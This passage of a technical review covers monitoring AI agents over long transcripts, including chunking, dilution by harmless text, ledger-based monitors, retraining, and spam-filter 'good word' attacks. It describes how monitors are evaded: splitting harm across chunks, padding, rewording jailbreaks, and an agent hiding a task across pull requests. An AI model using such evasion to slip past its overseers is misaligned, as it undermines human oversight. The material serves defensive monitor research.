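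The subtraction gives a missed fault no more weight than a rejected correct plan, but short reviews still do better under most other weightings. If 1% of plans are faulty, reviews of one or two actions do best in Han and colleagues' results unless a missed fault is more than about 240 times as bad as a wrongly rejected plan. Beyond that point, the best long reviews were hardly better than rejecting every plan.

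#### Missing results

In the shop, most of the drop in the monitor's performance came from missing information. When a monitor reviews eight planned actions together, the agent hasn't carried out any of them, so the monitor can't see what the earlier ones would return. It may have to decide whether to approve a refund before anyone has looked up the order. When the researchers supplied the missing results, the share of correct eight-action plans that Llama rejected fell from 93.5% to 29%, and its overall result rose from 0.035 to 0.490. When they added the same amount of meaningless text instead, Llama rejected about as many correct plans as before.

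This is therefore not a case of dilution. Because finished transcripts contain the results, the advice to review one or two actions doesn't carry over to them directly. It matters more for a monitor that has to approve a batch of actions in advance. But Llama still did best with two actions when the results were supplied. In the second setting, supplying the results removed only 38% of the rise in wrongly rejected plans, partly because fewer results were available. The rest of the rise is unexplained.

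Han and colleagues also tested whether a new threshold could fix long reviews. In the shop it couldn't, because all the models became worse at ranking faulty plans above correct ones. With the apps, the larger models ranked plans about as well with eight actions as with two, which suggests that their threshold had shifted. But resetting the threshold closed at most half of the gap between long reviews and single-action reviews.

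A fault in the middle of a review was harder to find than one at the end. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-14B, caught every fault in the last of eight actions but only 23.7% of those in the fourth. That perfect score is misleading, because the model also rejected every correct plan of that length. Splitting a transcript into small chunks may still help, because fewer positions are then far from either end of a chunk.

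#### Where to cut

Cutting a transcript can also split a harmful passage. If a passage is four messages long and the cuts come every 20 messages at arbitrary points, the chance that a cut falls inside it is 3 in 20. Overlapping chunks avoid this. If a new chunk of 20 messages starts every 10 messages, any passage of up to 11 messages lies entirely within at least one chunk, but this means reading almost everything twice.

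The best chunk size also depends on what the monitor looks for. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a tool timeout, which a monitor can identify from a single tool call, whereas finding an inconsistency across a conversation requires the full transcript. The guide suggests starting with whole transcripts for an overview and then running more precise checks on chunks. A designer could also split the transcript where the agent moves from planning to execution, or from execution to reporting, so that each chunk covers one stage of the task.

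### A fresh call for each chunk

A designer could save tokens by sending the chunks one after another in the same conversation, so that the instructions appear only once. The monitor would then see its earlier verdicts, which may influence the next one. *AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026) measured this influence with 11 models and 75,898 calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. They judged each item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

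Earlier answers shifted later ones by only about 5 percentage points on average. Relative to its spread, the shift was roughly twice as large for items on which a model's answers already varied when it judged each item alone. Earlier answers therefore affect borderline chunks most, and a monitor's value often depends on how it judges those chunks.

Shortening the conversation didn't help, since five earlier answers had about the same effect as fifty. Five one-sided answers also had that effect wherever they came in a longer history. Sid-Ali therefore recommends judging each item in a new conversation, or balancing the earlier answers if that isn't possible. A monitor can hardly balance them, because nearly all the chunks it reads are harmless.

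The direction of the shift in a monitor is harder to predict. Histories of "no" had about 1.6 times the effect of histories of "yes", but in Sid-Ali's questions "no" meant that something was wrong. A monitor that checks whether each chunk is harmful would build up a long history of "no" answers meaning that nothing is wrong. Both the word and its meaning seemed to contribute to the effect, so it's unclear which would have more influence in a monitor. The paper is also inconsistent about the sign of its main measure. Conformity with the history is positive in the definition but negative in the results. One small model, Qwen3 4B, appeared to shift away from the history.

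Making a fresh call for each chunk avoids the problem, whatever its direction. Repeating 1,000 tokens of instructions for each of 25 chunks adds only 24,000 tokens, or about 5% of a 500,000-token transcript. The calls can also run at the same time. The designer can use some of the saved time and money to repeat the user's original request in every call, since that is the context the monitor is most likely to need.

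### How many alarms a team would have to check

A low false alarm rate per chunk can create a lot of work, because false alarms accumulate over the chunks of a transcript. Suppose a monitor splits each session into 25 chunks, scores the session by its highest-scoring chunk, and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chunks. If its errors are independent, it wrongly flags 1 − 0.999^25, or 2.47%, of harmless sessions.

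Suppose a team runs 10,000 sessions, 2% of them are harmful, and the monitor catches 80% of those. It raises 160 correct alarms and about 242 false ones, so about 40% of its alarms are real. The 2% is about the rate of severe monitor evasion in the public coding sessions from SWE-chat. Nearly half of those cases came from a single user, whose projects had explicit rules for code review, so another team's rate could be very different. The table shows how the workload changes with the two rates.

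| Harmful sessions | False alarms per harmless chunk | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.1% | 160 | 242 | 40% |
| 2% | 1% | 160 | 2,177 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 8 | 247 | 3% |

Teams can't tell from the sprint experiment which row applies to them. Its chunked monitor raised no false alarms in 293 harmless transcripts, but the true rate could still be 1% per transcript, which would mean about 98 false alarms among the 9,800 harmless sessions in the first row.

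Chunking makes each alarm much quicker to check, because the monitor can report which chunk caused it. A person needs about 25 hours to read a 500,000-token transcript, but only about an hour to read one of its 25 chunks. Checking 402 alarms would therefore take about 400 hours instead of 10,000, although a reviewer will often need to look at other parts of the transcript before deciding.

### Harm spread over several chunks

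Chunking works worst when no single chunk looks harmful. For example, an agent may report that a change is ready to merge without having run the review that the project requires. The report looks normal, and the omission isn't visible in any one chunk. To notice it, a monitor has to know that the review is required and check the entire session to confirm that it never ran.

*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, studied 50 harmful tasks split into subtasks that each seemed harmless. The tasks fell into eight categories, including fraud and harassment. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused about 50% of the tasks when it received them whole but only 10% when it received them in parts. Language models acting as monitors inferred whether the intent was malicious with up to 86% accuracy, and they did much better when they saw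 the harmful goal stated directly.

Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers mixed unrelated harmless subtasks into the sequence. Better prompts and groups of monitors didn't reliably help, and more capable models weren't necessarily better monitors.

#### One message or the whole conversation

The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues gives a more precise estimate of how much less a monitor catches when it reads split tasks in pieces. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful transcripts while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. The same model caught 96% when it saw the whole conversation so far. Seeing the whole conversation also improved the AUC for all nine models the researchers tested both ways.

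A monitor could catch 78% of split tasks from single messages partly because many of the tasks weren't perfectly split. The model that wrote the transcripts knew the final goal and sometimes acted on it early. In 312 of 512 transcripts, the agent did something clearly harmful before the step that was meant to complete the goal. The loss from reading single messages would probably be larger if every step looked harmless.

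Mixing in harmless requests lowered recall by only 1 to 5 percentage points here, far less than in the 2025 study. The monitors were newer, but the dilution was also mild. The added requests lengthened the average harmful transcript from about 30 messages to 42, and the longest real sessions are many times longer. The 10% limit on false alarms was also generous. In the example with 10,000 sessions, it would allow 980 false alarms alongside about 191 correct ones. At a 2% limit, most of the main monitor setups had no usable threshold, because they gave too many harmless transcripts the highest score.

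#### Adding up weak signals

A monitor that keeps only the highest chunk score can't detect a pattern of weak signals. Suppose five chunks of a harmful session score 0.3 each and the other 20 score 0.05 each. The highest score is 0.3, which may be well below the threshold. If the monitor instead treats the scores as independent probabilities and calculates the chance that at least one chunk is harmful, the session scores 0.94.

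But a harmless session of 25 chunks that each score 0.05 reaches 72% under the same rule. At 100 chunks, the harmless session scores 99.4% and the harmful one 99.9%. Adding up weak signals therefore catches some spread-out harm in short sessions, but in long ones the many small scores from harmless chunks outweigh the few larger ones.

*Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?* (2026) found that scoring a transcript in pieces can be less accurate than scoring it in a single reading. Language models rated transcripts of an autism assessment that lasts about an hour. The researchers built synthetic sessions and compared ratings of the whole session with combined ratings of separate episodes. They measured agreement with the correct ratings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

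Rating episodes separately helped when 60% of them were misleading: agreement was 0.59, compared with 0.27 to 0.32 for whole-session ratings. In the most realistic condition, however, whole-session ratings reached 0.48 to 0.52, while the best way of combining episode ratings reached only 0.31. Averaging only the episodes that contained relevant evidence, which a real system couldn't identify as reliably, raised agreement only to 0.43. Taking the highest episode rating was worse than averaging in both long conditions.

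Some harm, like an overall clinical rating, depends on the whole session, while a single act such as deleting a database is harmful by itself. A team that wants to catch both kinds could score each chunk for harmful acts and read the whole transcript for patterns. It would have to set a false-alarm limit for the two checks combined, because a harmless session could trigger either.

### Recording the facts before judging them

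*Paranoid Monitors*, from Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a two-stage monitor as another way to connect distant passages. The first stage processes the full transcript and fills in a ledger, a short structured record of facts such as whom the user wanted to pay and whom the agent paid. The second stage receives only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

In the original task, a user asks an agent to work out from her emails how much she owes her friends and then to pay them. The researchers built four tests around such payments:

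- The agent sends money to an address that differs by one letter from the correct one.
- The user asks the agent to pay someone by role, such as the head of logistics. A file names that person, but the agent pays someone else.
- The agent makes several small transfers that together amount to a prohibited large one.
- The user allows payments for one purpose only, and the agent pays for another.

All four require the monitor to compare or combine facts from different places. A chunk that shows a transfer to Olivia looks fine unless the monitor also has the information that the head of logistics is Jake.

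The main measure was the gap in suspicion scores, meaning the average for malicious transcripts minus the average for harmless ones. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, an ordinary monitor's gap shrank to about 0 in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, while the ledger monitor's gap stayed above 1.5 in most of the tests. The test with a restriction on payments was the only one in which the ledger helped all seven Claude models.

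#### What the ledger monitor had been told

The improvement is hard to interpret because the two monitors received different information. The ordinary monitor had to look for anything suspicious, while the ledger monitor's first stage had a separate prompt for each test that told it what to check. In three of the four tests, this stage also gave a verdict of pass or fail, and the second stage's instructions linked a pass to a score of 1 and a fail to a score of 4 or 5. A reliable first stage could therefore produce a large gap almost by itself.

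The ordinary monitor's instructions may also have hurt its performance. They said that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious, even though the monitor's task was to find unauthorised payments. A fairer test would give both monitors the same list of checks. It would also run all four ledger prompts on every transcript and count the false alarms from all four, since in real use nobody knows in advance which violation to expect.

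In the test with several small transfers, the ledger's neutral wording sometimes made the payments look so routine that the second stage gave them a low score. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little from the ledger on the harder tests. However, the neutral first stage did avoid refusals by Haiku 4.5. As an ordinary monitor, that model had refused to evaluate any of the split transfers in transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering.

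Each combination of test, length and position had only 20 transcripts. If a monitor caught 16 of 20 harmful cases, its true recall could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The test with small transfers also provides little evidence about dilution, because added filler made up only about 6% of the text in its longest transcripts, compared with more than half in the other three tests.

#### Ledgers built from chunks

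Since the first stage reads the whole transcript, it can overlook a fact for the same reasons an ordinary monitor overlooks harm. A natural extension is to extract facts from each chunk and judge them together. If each of 25 chunks contributes 200 tokens, the second stage reads only 5,000 tokens.

This works only if the first stage records facts that don't yet look important. Suppose recognising the harm takes three facts, each from a different chunk. If the first stage records each relevant fact 90% of the time, independently of the others, the judge gets all three 73% of the time. At 80% per fact, the judge gets all three 51% of the time. A list of things to always record, such as permissions, recipients, deletions and claims about tests, would help with the harms the designer has thought of.

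Pramod and colleagues tested a less specific version, in which one model call picks out at least five quotations relevant to how suspicious the agent is, and a second call judges only those quotations and the user's first message. With one model, this method caught 93% of the split tasks, slightly fewer than a monitor that read the whole conversation. With another, it caught 86%, while the whole-conversation monitor caught 96%. It timed its first flag better with both models, more often raising it after the agent's first harmful step but before the goal was complete. With the first model, it flagged within that window in 50% of harmful transcripts, compared with 17% for the whole-conversation monitor, which usually flagged too early.

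Other researchers keep the original text available so that the judge doesn't depend only on what the first stage noticed. *TRACE* (2026) compresses the safety evidence in a long record and gives the judge both the compressed version and the full record. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) organises evidence about a coding agent's behaviour and links it to its sources. This generally made monitors better at identifying important decisions and finding the evidence for them. In one example, the monitor noticed that an agent's backup code had changed how an experiment was randomised. A person can check a claim like that quickly if it links to the relevant lines.

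A ledger can also carry over from one session to the next. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several pull requests. Showing monitors more of the history didn't solve the problem, but a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught the agent. Harm can even be spread over many user accounts, so that a complete transcript is only one piece of it. In simulated traffic, a monitor that grouped weak signals from different accounts caught such misuse earlier than monitors that scored each transcript separately, but its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

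## Training monitors on diluted examples

Chunking changes how much harmless text a monitor reads around a harmful act. Developers can also change how the monitor scores what it reads through adversarial training, which uses examples made to defeat the monitor. For dilution, these examples are harmful passages surrounded by harmless text. Researchers working on spam filters in the 2000s tried both methods.

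### How innocuous words outweigh spam words

Naive Bayes, a classic type of spam filter, learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It then adds up the evidence from all the words in a message:

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the first term is 0, and that the filter flags any message with a total above 0. A message contains three words that are 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Each adds ln 20, or about 3, for a total of about 9. A word that is half as common in spam adds ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Adding thirteen such words brings the total just below 0, so the filter lets the message through even though it still contains the three spam words.

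Adding neutral words doesn't change this sum, so it doesn't help spam get through as it can with a filter that averages. The sender has to add words that the filter counts as evidence of legitimate mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many such words were needed, using two filters trained on mail that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding 150 well-chosen words or fewer would get half of the blocked spam past either filter. If the sender could test messages on the filter first, 30 words were enough.

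Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam to the filters. Many spammers were already padding their mail this way, so the filters had probably learned from ordinary training data that such words were a bad sign. In effect, this was accidental adversarial training, and it worked only against padding that spammers already used.

### Splitting a message into parts

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, split each message into two or three parts and treated it as spam if any part was. Their filter estimates the probability p that each part is spam and gives the whole message a probability of 1 − Π(1 − p), where Π multiplies the values of 1 − p for all the parts. The training labels show only whether a whole message is spam, so the filter has to learn which kinds of parts are responsible.

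They sorted 36,674 messages by date, trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next. In the test batches, they padded half of the spam with up to 500 innocuous words. They set the thresholds so that 90% of flagged messages were spam. The table gives recall for two ordinary filters and four ways of splitting. The last column estimates recall for the padded half alone, assuming the filters caught the unpadded half as often as before.

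| Filter | Recall without padding | Recall with 500 words added to half the spam | Estimated recall on padded spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes, whole message | 98.4% | 50.0% | 2% |
| Logistic regression, whole message | 98.6% | 56.7% | 15% |
| Split into top and bottom halves | 97.2% | 67.3% | 37% |
| Split by projection onto typical spam and typical legitimate mail | 93.8% | 60.7% | 28% |
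| Split by subtracting typical spam and typical legitimate mail | 97.4% | 56.5% | 16% |
| Split into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking words | 96.3% | 92.7% | 89% |

Splitting by type of word worked far better than the other splitting methods because the padding ended up in the legitimate-looking part, where it couldn't offset the spam-like words. When Jorgensen and colleagues used the same learning algorithm without splitting, it did about as badly as logistic regression. The benefit therefore came from how they split the message, and three of their four splitting methods gave little protection.

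Splitting the message in half failed because long padding filled both halves. Recall fell further, to 50.6%, when the researchers spread the padding through the message instead of adding it at the end. Splitting a transcript into chunks has the same weakness, since harmless text can fill most of a chunk. So a designer might also group an agent's actions by type, for example by scoring commands that delete files or change permissions separately from those that only read.

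Ignoring the legitimate-looking words doesn't work as well. When the researchers discarded everything except the spam-like words, padding had no effect, but recall never exceeded 75.7%. Discarding harmless content removes information that helps a filter interpret the rest.

Jorgensen and colleagues also tested a filter that classifies messages by how well they compress. By default it read only the first 2,500 bytes of a message, which cut off some of the padding at the end. With 500 added words, its recall fell to 70.2% when it read 5,000 bytes and to 62.7% when it read 10,000. A filter can seem resistant to dilution because it skips added text, but it would also miss any harmful content after the cut-off.

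### Retraining on padded mail

Lowd and Meek had preliminary evidence that frequent retraining helped, especially if the newest messages counted for more. Jorgensen and colleagues tested retraining in more detail by also adding innocuous words to half of the spam in the training data. Ten words per message were enough to raise logistic regression's recall on the most heavily padded test batches by about a third. The filter that split messages by type of word got slightly worse but was still the best.

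When the training messages had 30 or more added words, padding made spam easier to catch. The filters had learned to treat the padding itself as a sign of spam, because the researchers had padded only spam and drew the words for training and testing from the same list of 1,000. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the filters would be much less effective against a sender who chose other words.

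An extreme test showed how much this match mattered. The researchers padded all the spam with every legitimate-looking word that the filter used, and logistic regression caught only 5.7% of it. After they added the same words to the training spam, the padding still helped spam get past naive Bayes but none of the other filters. Those filters had only learned to recognise that particular set of words, so the second result doesn't show that retraining solved the problem.

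### Fine-tuning a monitor for long transcripts

Martin and Roger found a similar limit when they tried to improve a monitor of coding agents. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, meaning they continued the finished model's training on task-specific examples, which were up to 65,000 tokens long.

In one version, they inserted synthetic one-line attacks into real transcripts and used the same instructions as in their tests. The monitor became much better at finding very similar insertions. It showed no statistically significant improvement on the harder test, where an agent disables a firewall after a long stretch of unrelated work, though a small gain is still possible.

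In the other version, they generated artificial logs that a program could label automatically. One was a record of company spending and a policy on which employees needed approval for which purchases. The monitor had to check the entries against the policy, which required connecting a rule with a distant detail. Training on these logs slightly improved detection of the inserted attacks but made the monitor worse at the firewall test. More varied logs didn't help either.

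Even the small gain from the logs may be an overestimate. Martin and Roger reported the type of log that did best on the inserted attacks, and the best of several results is usually partly due to luck.

The monitor trained on insertions could succeed by looking for a command that didn't fit its surroundings. This helps catch some attacks, but not a disabled firewall, which can look like part of a normal task. Martin and Roger likewise suspect that training mainly made the monitor more sensitive to out-of-place commands. The large gain on similar insertions still shows that the original model wasn't using all of its ability to search long text.

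A designer could test what such a monitor has learned by inserting harmless but equally out-of-place commands into harmless transcripts, such as one that prints the date in the middle of a database repair. If the monitor flags those too, it has learned to detect insertions rather than harm. Training the monitor on such commands as well would make this shortcut less useful. Padding legitimate mail as well as spam might have had a similar effect on the spam filters.

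More training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on 153,581 examples of misbehaviour and harmless work to test whether misbehaviour that is easy to produce in bulk would teach the model to recognise subtler kinds, such as exploiting a loophole in a task. The model improved mostly on misbehaviour similar to the training examples. They didn't test dilution, and they left out training examples longer than 32,768 tokens, but the result is relevant because a monitor for long transcripts would have to generalise to new kinds of harm as well as to new lengths.

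### Varied synthetic data

Anthropic's classifiers against misuse are a much larger attempt at training on varied data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the classifier should block or allow. Theirs covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or only chemical weapons in some experiments. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for every category on the list. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these examples or applied known methods of getting around safeguards, sometimes several at once.

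For some versions, the researchers also had a language model invent new attacks, including long conversations. They kept only attacks that produced a harmful answer to the original question, because poor attacks made the classifier worse. They balanced these with roughly as many harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together they made up less than 2% of the training data. A later version left them out because the harmless questions were so similar to the harmful ones that they confused the classifier.

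Adding synthetic harmless examples improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already included a large pool of ordinary harmless text. Without them, the classifier was less precise about where harmful content began, so it caught fewer attacks at the same limit on false alarms. By analogy, a monitor trained on diluted harm probably also needs harmless texts of the same length and on the same subjects. Otherwise it may learn to treat long texts or certain kinds of filler as suspicious.

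Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of transformation all generally improved results. In an automated test of 5,681 attempts that used transformations absent from training, the model with classifiers blocked more than 95%, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers had therefore learned more than the specific transformations in their training data. But all the attempts concerned chemical weapons, the subject of the training data, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of harm.

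### One label for a long text

Long training examples create another problem, because a label such as "harmful" applies to the whole text. If half of the exchanges that begin with the same harmless introduction later turn harmful, ordinary training teaches a monitor to give that introduction a score of about 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem in the successor to these classifiers by changing how they trained its probe. They weight each token's error by e^z, where z is the probe's score for the text around that token. Training then concentrates on the passages that look most harmful, and the probe can score a harmless introduction as harmless with little penalty. False alarms in harmless exchanges also get a high weight, so the probe learns to avoid them. They got the best results by combining this weighting with the averaging over 16 neighbouring tokens.

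The weights come from a softmax, so very long examples could also dilute the weight on harmful tokens. Suppose 50 tokens in a harmful exchange score 4 and all the others score −4. Those 50 tokens get 99% of the weight if the exchange has 1,000 tokens, 88% if it has 20,000 and 13% if it has a million. A method that works well on short training examples may therefore need changes to work on very long ones.

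### Red-teaming and costs

Red-teaming means trying to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues red-teamed their guarded model by offering up to $15,000 for a method that would get it to answer ten dangerous questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None submitted a method that produced answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

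The most successful participants mostly reworded requests to look harmless or got the model to write very long answers. Long answers could earn points from the automated grader through volume, even if much of the content was of little use, so here the extra length led the grader to overestimate harm.

The system these people tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. The later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. But its false alarms were much more common on questions close to the subject it monitored. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% of those in a harder, more specialised one.

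Cunningham and colleagues later had people test practical versions, with these results. A "serious vulnerability" means a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
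| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a combined probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last system clearly uses less compute than the first, but it's less certain that it is more robust. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on the last system. They found only one, which is encouraging but could be luck. The systems also differed in their models and in how much of the conversation they read, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training data contributed.

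### Were long padded inputs tested?

Sharma and colleagues included a warning in their input classifier's instructions that a harmful request may be buried in a large amount of harmless-looking content. Their output classifier is partly protected against dilution because it scores the answer after every token and stops it as soon as the score crosses the threshold. Later harmless text can't undo that decision, though earlier text can still affect the score.

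Neither paper appears to report a separate test with long padded inputs. In their experiments on classifier size, Sharma and colleagues excluded training examples longer than 100,000 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues truncated the exchanges they used to analyse their probes to 20,000 tokens. The average input in a sample of 1,000 real exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot was about 19,300 tokens, so many real inputs were probably longer than that limit.

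If some testers tried padding, the low number of vulnerabilities is indirect evidence that it rarely worked. But testers who are paid for successful attacks use whatever seems most promising, so their attempts don't cover all lengths and positions evenly. A developer who wants to know how recall changes between 10,000 and 500,000 tokens has to measure it directly.

### What training adds to pooling and chunking

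Pooling and chunking rely on a monitor's scores, so neither helps when the monitor scores a harmful passage near 0. Training can teach a monitor to recognise harm that it would otherwise miss even in a short text. It can also teach a monitor to handle long texts, as it did for the attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on long prompts. A monitor trained this way can read a transcript in one pass, without overlapping chunks or repeated checks.

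A developer can tell these two benefits apart only by testing the same harmful cases with and without added text, before and after training. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of short cases and 50% of long ones before training, and 95% and 65% afterwards, with the same false-positive rate throughout. It has got better at recognising harm, but dilution still lowers its catch rate by 30 percentage points. If it instead catches 80% of short cases and 75% of long ones after training, dilution lowers the rate by only 5 points, so the monitor has become much more resistant to dilution without getting better at recognising harm.

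The test cases should also differ from the training data in several ways, preferably one at a time at first. A monitor trained to find stolen data in code repositories could be tested on stolen data in office documents, then on disabled security settings in code, and finally on disabled security settings in office documents. If it fails only with the new documents, it has probably learned something about the filler. If it fails only with the new harm, it needs more varied harmful examples, and longer training texts are unlikely to help.

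In *The Oversight Gap*, the short-session results did not predict which two monitors would do badly on long sessions. Before relying on a monitor trained on 65,000-token transcripts to review transcripts of 200,000 or 500,000 tokens, a team should therefore test it at those lengths, with the harm placed at the beginning, in the middle and at the end.

Testing monitors on real incidents is the best protection against shortcuts that come from how researchers build their examples. No researcher inserted the test deletion in the session that Zhang described, so a monitor can't find it by looking for signs of insertion. A team may have only a few dozen real incidents, and it should not use them to train monitors or to choose between training methods. If it picks the best of ten monitors by their scores on 30 incidents, the winning score will probably overstate how well that monitor works.
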